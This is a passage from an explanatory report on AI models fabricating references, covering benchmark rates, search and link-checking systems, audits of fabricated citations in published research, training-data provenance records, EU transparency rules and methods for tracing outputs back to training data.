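This test also shows how much a model's ranking can depend on how often it declines to give a reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time. When it did give a reference, 21.3% of those responses were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated references in 13.0% of responses. Opus 4.8 is the better choice for avoiding invented references, but Sonnet 4.5 gives about twice as many real ones.

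A reference can also name a real paper but list the wrong authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier about equally often (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus 4.6 listed the right authors for 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet 4.5 for only 28.7%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the co-authors were invented. A checker that compares only titles, like the one in *GhostCite*, would give the two models nearly the same score.

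### Why the rates differ so much

Two models appear in all three of these audits, which makes it possible to see how far the test itself affects the result.

| Test and what it counts | DeepSeek V3.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite*, search off: title not found | 14.7% | 44.2% |
| *How LLMs Cite*, strict matching: not found | 28.9% | 33.5% |
| *How LLMs Cite*, looser matching: not found | 14.0% | 11.8% |
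| Topaz and colleagues: no reference with a working identifier | 54.6% | 63.5% |

DeepSeek is three times as reliable as Llama in the first row and slightly less reliable in the third. A model's fabrication rate doesn't mean much without the prompt and the matching rule used to measure it.

The amount of computation a model uses when answering also affects how often it fabricates references. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 the title and abstract of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without search. At the low reasoning setting, their program verified 78.3% of the references and found no plausible match for 12.4%. At the high setting, with the same weights, it verified 84.8% and found no plausible match for 6.8%, so apparent fabrications fell by nearly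 half.

Fabrication rates differ widely between fields in every audit. In *GhostCite*, the average rate across models was 29% for computational linguistics and 80% for digital libraries. Naser found 27% for language processing and AI and 50% for structural engineering. Mobini and colleagues could verify between 53% and 86% of the references from GPT-5.5 at low effort, depending on the field.

The most likely explanation is how often a work appears in the training data, as the theory of once-seen facts predicts. Structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals that few web pages quote, while AI papers are free online and widely discussed. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports a correlation between a paper's citation count and how often models invent its authors. Publication date matters for the same reason. In *GhostCite*, 28% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with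 99% of those dated 2025, most of which were too new for the models to have seen.

However, some differences between fields come from the test itself. Grok 4 Fast had a 100% fabrication rate in artificial intelligence because it made up titles from pieces of the example papers in the prompt. Fabrication rates will also look too high in fields that databases index poorly, as they did for the Ukrainian statutes.

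Size is the most consistent factor in the differences between models. For every developer with several sizes in Topaz and colleagues' test, the smallest model gave the fewest verifiable references. Llama 4 Scout's rate was 2.2%, compared with 36.5% for the larger Maverick. Newer models don't always do better. Naser's strict rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Under the looser threshold, the rates moved in the same directions but by less.

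### The newest models

The lowest rates come from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a November test of Thai law that gave 33 models 500 questions based on court decisions. When citing statutes from memory, Claude Fable 5.2 invented 1 of the 4,940 sections it cited, Gemini 4 Argon invented 1 of 3,692, and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%.

These rates are hundreds of times lower than those for biomedical papers, but the tasks are too different to attribute the gap to newer models. As with the Ukrainian statutes, a wrongly guessed section number will often match a real section. Citing real sections also doesn't guarantee a good answer. The best of the 33 models scored 7.78 out of 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use, even with a search tool.

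### Systems that search

Search should prevent most fabrication, because the system can copy a reference from a page it has found. But in *GhostCite*, the average fabrication rate rose slightly with search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, from 52.7% to 54.8%, and GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. This comparison is poor evidence about search because the team used a third-party service's switches, which may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

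In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch reported on ten systems that do search. They checked links instead of references. If a link failed to open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that the page once existed, and as hallucinated if it didn't. The systems date from 2024 and 2025, and the samples range from 296 to 11,309 links.

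| System | Links that failed | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, meaning they expect the true rates to be higher. But the true rates could also be lower, because the archive has never saved some real pages, and those would count as hallucinated once they went offline.

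A system that copies addresses from a search index will sometimes copy stale links, which once worked but have since died. GPT-4o with search had no stale links, which suggests that its dead links came from the model's memory and not from the search results. If so, a system can search the web and still cite partly from memory.

Deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the simpler search systems. Nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini, so the combined rate can't be generalized to all agents. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the simpler systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited.

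In a separate experiment, the researchers gave models a small program that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, but when the researchers opened a sample of these in a browser, most worked or at least existed. GPT-5-nano improved much less because it kept proposing links that the program had already flagged. The method required no retraining, and the improvement is far larger than any that training alone has produced for citing from memory.

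A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Legal research tools are the best-known example. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial tools that query a database of case law before answering, and Naboulsi cites the tools' error rates as 17% to 33%. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it stated the law wrongly or claimed support from a source that didn't give it, so these rates include ordinary errors and misattributions, not just invented cases.

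*NitiBench+* describes a kind of misattribution that is easy to miss. In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Thai Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the relevant section did not list siblings as heirs, though Parliament added them in 2015. A model cited the right section but gave the wrong answer because it used the current text.

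Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open models the correct sections in either the old or the current wording. With the current wording, scores fell by 0.25 points out of 10 on amended law and by 0.79 points on repealed law, which has no text in the current statute book. The usual citation score did not reflect the drop because the section number was right. A search system can avoid this problem only if its index records when each version was in force. Here a provenance record helps directly, even if no model is trained on it.

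### Fabricated references in print

The largest audit of published work, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. The researchers searched for each reference's title in two large indexes, used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, and then searched Google Scholar.

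Some real references always fail such a search because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so the team subtracted the share that had no match before language models became common. If 1.0% of references had no match then and 1.3% have none now, they would attribute the extra 0.3% to fabrication, without deciding which references are fabricated. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers. They estimate a total of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025, assuming that the trend to August continued to the end of the year.

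The subtraction works only if ordinary errors stayed at their old level. If authors began citing more works that the databases don't cover, the estimate would be too high. The team also lowered the estimate by checking only titles and by accepting a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. The non-existent article credited to Williamson and Piattoeva would probably have passed.

Topaz and colleagues published another large audit in *The Lancet* in May, covering 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central. The team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the authors works. That is about 1 in 24,000 references. Newspapers tend to quote the rate per paper instead, which Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says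 analysis* (2026) gives as one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The *Lancet* team used AI to separate fabrications from clerical errors by setting aside formatting differences such as abbreviated titles. According to *Practical Neurology*, the team estimated how many of the flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabrications they missed.

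Topaz and colleagues probably missed most fabricated references. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they checked only references that carried a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23%. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could include it only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. Topaz and colleagues describe many of their cases this way. Their 2025 rate of one paper in 458 means that about 0.008% of references were fabricated, by a rough calculation from their averages. Zhao, Wang and colleagues' figure for the same archive is more than 30 times as high.

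*GhostCite* was one of two smaller audits in which people made the final decision. Its program flagged 2,530 references in 56,381 papers from AI and security conferences, and sixteen assistants spent about a month looking for them. They found that 1,301 were real, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 136 were real works with wrong details. They could not trace the other 603. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025.

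Even an untraceable reference does not necessarily come from an AI model. One of the 603 is in a 2022 security paper, which cites a non-existent article called "Heimdallr" and places it in the proceedings of a real conference. Wrong details can also spread without AI. Sixteen papers cite a well-known article on image recognition under the same wrong title, apparently because the "cite" button on a conference website supplied it.

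Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked suspicious references by hand in papers from language-processing conferences. They found hallucinated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28% of papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). All four audits find a steep rise, despite using different methods and covering different literatures, so the trend is much better established than any of the rates.

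### Where the fabrications gather

Most affected papers contain only a few fabrications. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Authors seem to accept some invented references among many real ones, which fits the mixed lists that models produce in tests. One exception, a surgery paper in the *Lancet* audit, had 18 fabricated references out of 30.

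Fabrication rates are higher in fields and papers whose wording suggests heavy use of AI, and among small teams and less experienced authors. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on similar papers without them. The invented references tend to credit scientists who are already well known.

Checks before publication catch few fabricated references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When they followed bioRxiv preprints into journals, 85% of the unmatched references were still in the published versions. In *GhostCite*'s survey, 23 of 30 reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly. Publishers also rarely correct the record afterwards. They had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit. The references therefore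 stay available for other authors to copy and for developers to train on.

### Better models, more fabrications

Fabricated references in print kept rising while many models became more accurate. Both can happen together because the number that reach print depends on how many references authors take from AI, what share of those are invented, and what share of the invented ones nobody catches. If authors take a million references from AI in one year, 20% are invented and half of those go uncaught, 100,000 reach print. If a better model cuts the invented share to 10% but authors take four million references, and half of the invented ones still go uncaught, the total doubles to 200,000.

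The timing doesn't establish the cause either. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest AI search and research tools, which made it easy to generate whole reference lists, may explain the delay. The *Lancet* team say they cannot use their data to distinguish careless use of AI from paper mills or deliberate misconduct.

Comparing models over time has the same limitation. Naser suggests that some models do better than others because their pretraining included more scholarly text, or because post-training made them cite only when confident. GPT-5-mini's results fit both explanations, since it favoured open-access papers and gave fewer references per answer than most. Developers change the data, model size, post-training and search tools between releases, and seldom publish enough detail to separate the effects. If a company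 trained a model on source-tracked data and added a link checker in the same release, the fabrication rate could fall to almost nothing, but Rao and colleagues' results suggest that the link checker alone could have caused the drop.

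## Audits of training data and attempts to trace outputs to it

Tracing each statement a model makes to the documents it learned from would help show how much source-tracked data contributed to a lower fabrication rate. A good provenance record can link a statement to its source up to the training run, but training doesn't preserve that link, so the record alone can't show which documents led to a given output.

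### Where the link breaks

Suppose a developer wants a model to know that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, dates from the 1962 World's Fair.

| Stage | What happens | What a good record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | A museum's web page states the fact | Address, publisher, date of the copy, licence |
| Expert check | A historian compares the page with newspapers from 1962 | Who checked it, when, against what, and the verdict |
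| Training set | An editor turns the sentence into a question and answer | Item number, changes made, version of the dataset |
| Training | The item slightly changes the model's weights, as millions of others do | Which items the model trained on, and how often |
| Output | The model tells a user about the Space Needle | Nothing that connects the sentence to the item |

In its simplest form, a training step changes the weights like this:

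*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) − *η* × *g*

Here *θ* is all the weights and *η* is the learning rate. The gradient *g* is the direction in which the model's loss on the current examples rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The final weights are the starting weights minus the sum of all these steps. You can't tell from them which examples produced them, just as you can't tell from a bank balance of $500 which deposits made it up. The same weights also hold what the model learned about unrelated subjects.

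A developer could save every training step, but each record would be as large as the model, and the log wouldn't show which steps a particular sentence depends on. Training a model to name its own sources, as Huang, Chen and colleagues did, doesn't show this either, because the model predicts a source's title from the same weights as every other word.

### What auditors found in dataset records

Records of where training data came from are often incomplete before training starts. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections, recording each dataset's names and links, languages, tasks, topics, licences, creators and original text sources. They propose that developers keep these details in a searchable file, like a bibliography for data.

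None of their fields records whether anyone checked that the text is true. The source is often a whole website, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, rather than a particular page. Even a complete record of this kind would contain much less than the one for the Space Needle.

GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three websites where developers share or list datasets, showed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets the auditors examined. The auditors searched papers and project pages by hand and cut the missing share to about 31%.

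Many of the listed licences were also wrong. Hugging Face labelled 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The auditors agreed on 176, found non-commercial or academic-only terms for 122, and found no licence for 164. They think contributors often mistook a project's code licence for one covering its data.

Source information was also missing, because developers repeatedly combine datasets into larger collections and then cite only the papers that introduced the datasets. The auditors had to go through about 500 papers to recover where the text came from, but the makers of 7% of the datasets had not disclosed the web pages they drew on.

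*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a later audit by the same initiative, covers 3,916 datasets and checks both each dataset's licence and the terms of its sources. The datasets' own licences limited 21% of the text to non-commercial use. Including restrictions on any of the sources raised the share to 99.8%, often because the text came from commercial AI models whose terms forbid using their output to build competitors.

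Text written by AI is a growing problem for provenance. The amount of synthetic text in these datasets rose from less than a thousandth of the amount of encyclopedia text in 2020 to a tenth in 2024. When a synthetic sentence has no source document, a record can list only the model that wrote it. The most common entry was ChatGPT with no version given, at 15% of synthetic datasets.

These audits measure permission and record-keeping, not accuracy, so a dataset with the wrong licence can still be entirely true. But a licence is one of the easier things to record, and if most entries lack one, a buyer should not assume that a dataset has a reliable record of who checked each claim. Both audits cover only public datasets. Companies that sell expert-written data may keep much better records, but outsiders can seldom check them.

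### What the EU summary discloses

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum content of that summary. The summary covers every stage of training, but developers must give much more detail about some kinds of data than others.

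| Kind of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one (over 3% of the public data of its type), and a general description of the rest |
| Websites the developer scraped | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
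| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it |
| Human-labelled data the developer commissioned | A description in words |

The European Commission does not require developers to list individual works or disclose the exact mix of sources, partly to protect trade secrets. Developers report the amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

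An expert-checked dataset would fall into the last row if the developer commissioned it, or the third row if the developer licensed it from a publisher. For a licensed dataset, the developer only has to tick "yes" and "text", so a dataset with a named source and an expert's verdict for every claim could look the same in the summary as one with neither.

The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission set enforcement to begin on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries in January, before enforcement began, and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

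They did find four from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored all five on clarity, completeness and other qualities. Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, got 93% for transparency and Phi-4 got 33%. The Phi-4 document's answer to a question about its data was that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information. The image company Bria scored 87%, but it used only licensed data, about which it had to disclose very little. A developer can therefore score highly by filling in the form well without making its data traceable.

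Orr (2026) objects more broadly to the EU rule and a similar Californian law, arguing in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of a dataset's contents leaves out the practices, standards and reasons behind it. For expert-curated data, these would include how the experts checked a claim and what they rejected.

### Matching an answer against the training text

If a developer publishes all its training data, anyone can search it for the words a model wrote. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, which does this for the open OLMo models. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

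The tool is fast because its makers sorted the corpus in advance. They took every position in the text and put these positions in order of the words that follow, as in a dictionary. All the copies of a phrase then sit next to each other, so the program can find them without reading the whole corpus. It then handles an answer in four steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the corpus, without running past the end of a sentence.
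2. It keeps the most distinctive ones. To rate a stretch, it multiplies the frequencies of its tokens, and lower products rank higher. Three tokens with frequencies of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 give 1 in a billion. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the team's test, keeps 23 stretches.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the question and answer.

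This takes about 4.5 seconds on average. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool highlighted those words and showed matching documents. Users can also open the original web address for most pretraining documents and judge whether the page is reliable.

Matched documents are not always relevant. An AI judge rated the relevance of the documents matched to 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that a statement is true or that the document caused the model to produce it. For example, the highlighted words might come after "It is a myth that" on the matched page.

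For a common fact, the tool also can't identify which document the model learned it from. Thousands of pages may give the date of the Space Needle, and the tool shows ten. An expert-checked dataset would usually be used in post-training, and post-training data make up only about 0.03% of the tokens. If the historian's sentence also appears in pretraining text, a match gives no reason to think the model learned it from the historian.

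Paraphrase causes the opposite problem, because a model can state what it learned from a document without repeating its words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) gives an example from programming, where renaming variables breaks a match into short fragments that appear in many files. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source first much less often than a rival method did.

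### Estimating which examples changed an answer

Influence methods estimate how a model's output would change if a particular example were added to or removed from its training data, and they don't depend on shared wording. The direct way to measure this change is to retrain the model without the example, but doing that for each of several hundred million documents would take too much computation.

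The usual shortcut compares gradients. Let *L*(*q*) be the model's loss on an output *q*, which is lower when the model gives that output a higher probability. Let *g*(*q*) be the gradient for that output and *g*(*m*) the gradient for a training example *m*. Adding the example changes the loss by approximately

change in *L*(*q*) ≈ −*g*(*q*) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(*m*)

The Hessian *H* is a table of numbers that describes how the gradients change as the weights change. An example makes an output more probable if training on the example and training on the output would move the weights in similar directions.

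Suppose a model has only two weights, *g*(*q*) is (2, 1), and we ignore *H*. An example with the gradient (1, 1) changes the loss by −(2 × 1 + 1 × 1) = −3, so it made the output more probable. An example with the gradient (−1, 1) changes it by −(−2 + 1) = +1, so it made the output less probable.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied this idea to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages it had trained on. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and scales all the gradients to the same length. Without the scaling, long and irrelevant passages tend to rank highest because their gradients are large. The compressed gradients still take up 87 terabytes.

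### Whether the influential documents state the fact

Chang and colleagues tested whether the passages that influence a model are the ones a person would cite. They used 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, and retrieved ten passages for each fact with each method. An automatic checker judged whether a passage stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

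| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Search by meaning | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Ordinary keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but those passages had less effect on the model. In another experiment, the probability rose by 0.52 points after training on Wikipedia sentences already labelled as stating each fact, and by 0.90 points after training on the sentences TrackStar picked.

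The influence test favours TrackStar somewhat, because the extra training step moves the weights along much the same gradient that TrackStar uses to choose passages. The model had also finished training, so it may already have learned most of what the labelled sentences could teach it. So although the experiment shows that a list of influential documents is a poor substitute for a list of citations, it doesn't show that the labelled sentences mattered little when the model first learned the facts.

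Many of the influential passages contain only part of the fact. For facts that appear 100 to 1,000 times in the corpus, about 40% of the passages state the fact, and another 40% share at least part of a name with it. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Presumably the model associates the name with Ethiopia. For the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about gaming and comics.

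The two kinds of passage overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text. The largest model in the study answered only 32% of the original questions correctly, so the overlap may be greater in today's models.

Tracing wrong answers was even less productive. Chang and colleagues looked at 1,592 questions the model got wrong and found a passage supporting the wrong answer for only 28.5% of them. Many of those answers were arguably right. For example, the model described Ricky Gervais as an actor when the expected answer was comedian, and he is both. For most of the real mistakes, the model seems to have guessed from partial matches, so there was no false document to remove.

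Tracing a fabricated reference back through the training data would probably lead to several accurate papers that each supplied part of it, so an expert who checked them all would find nothing to correct.

### Sources that are wrong, withdrawn or invented

Some errors come from a source, and keeping a detailed record of that source doesn't prevent them. For example, the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any work. A later version found that the checking program had caused most of these failures, and that only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated.

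A curator could have copied the first figure into a training set with the correct title, author and date, and an expert could have confirmed that the paper gave that figure. The figure would still have been wrong by a factor of more than 100. Both figures come from the same preprint, so the record would need a version number to show which one the model was trained on.

In the same case, the original program flagged 939 citations, of which at least 652 pointed to real works and none was fabricated. A developer who used it to clean a training set would have deleted hundreds of good references and kept all 13 invented ones, nine of them in papers from which the program had failed to extract any citations. Comparing author names helped only a little, and someone had to read the entries to find most of the fabrications.

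Invented references in published papers can also enter the training data of later models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for articles that don't exist, such as one credited to Williamson and Piattoeva. Developers often train models on open-access papers that contain these references, so the team expects new models to learn them.

They did not test any model for this. Fabricated references are still a small share of all references, but those that other authors copy are the most likely to cause trouble, because they will appear more often in a model's training data.

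### How citations in a prompt sway models

A real source helps only if the model weighs it sensibly. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested how seven models respond when a prompt attaches a citation to a claim. They used 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, half true and half false. They asked about each claim with a real citation, with a fabricated one and with none. The citations gave an author, venue and year but no text from the source.

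Fabricated citations made every model worse at judging true claims. The share of answers that an AI judge marked as hallucinated rose by 3 percentage points (DeepSeek V3.2) to 22 points (Llama 3.1 8B). For GPT-5.4 mini, it rose from 17.6% to 37.3%. Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 16 points. Citing a famous journal rather than an obscure one made almost no difference.

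Khurana and colleagues describe this as models deferring to authority, but the results for false claims suggest a different explanation for some models. Fabricated citations lowered error rates on false claims by 7 to 14 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. These models seem to have rejected more claims that came with a citation, whether true or false. In two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, errors rose on both true and false claims, which is harder to explain as a general tendency to reject cited claims.

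The real citations were also poorly matched to the claims. About half came from a different field, and those for general knowledge all came from the other three fields. A model could reasonably doubt a claim about history when the prompt cites a medical paper for it. The study therefore doesn't show how models treat a real citation that supports the claim. It does show that a citation alone can make an answer worse, even when the cited work exists.

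### What provenance records are still good for

Provenance records can't explain an individual output, but they let a developer find every training item that came from a bad source, remove or correct those items, and test whether that changed the model. Without a record, the developer would have to search the text for the error and would miss any copy with different wording.

Suppose a medical journal retracts a study, and 40 of the 10,000 answers in a fine-tuning set rely on it. The developer looks up the study in the records, removes those 40 answers, and fine-tunes a new copy of the base model on the rest. All three models then answer the same 100 questions about the study's claims. The results might look like this:

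| Model | Answers that repeat a withdrawn claim |
|---|---|
| Base model | 20 |
| Fine-tuned on all 10,000 answers | 55 |
| Fine-tuned without the 40 answers | 22 |

The 40 answers account for almost all of the increase from fine-tuning. The developer learns this without tracing individual outputs because the comparison measures the effect of the whole group. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

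This kind of test is affordable for a fine-tuning set, but seldom for pretraining. Deleting an item from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned it, so the developer has to train again. About 20 errors remain in this example because the base model had learned the withdrawn claims elsewhere. To correct these, the developer could add answers that explain the retraction, or give the model the retraction notice when a user asks.
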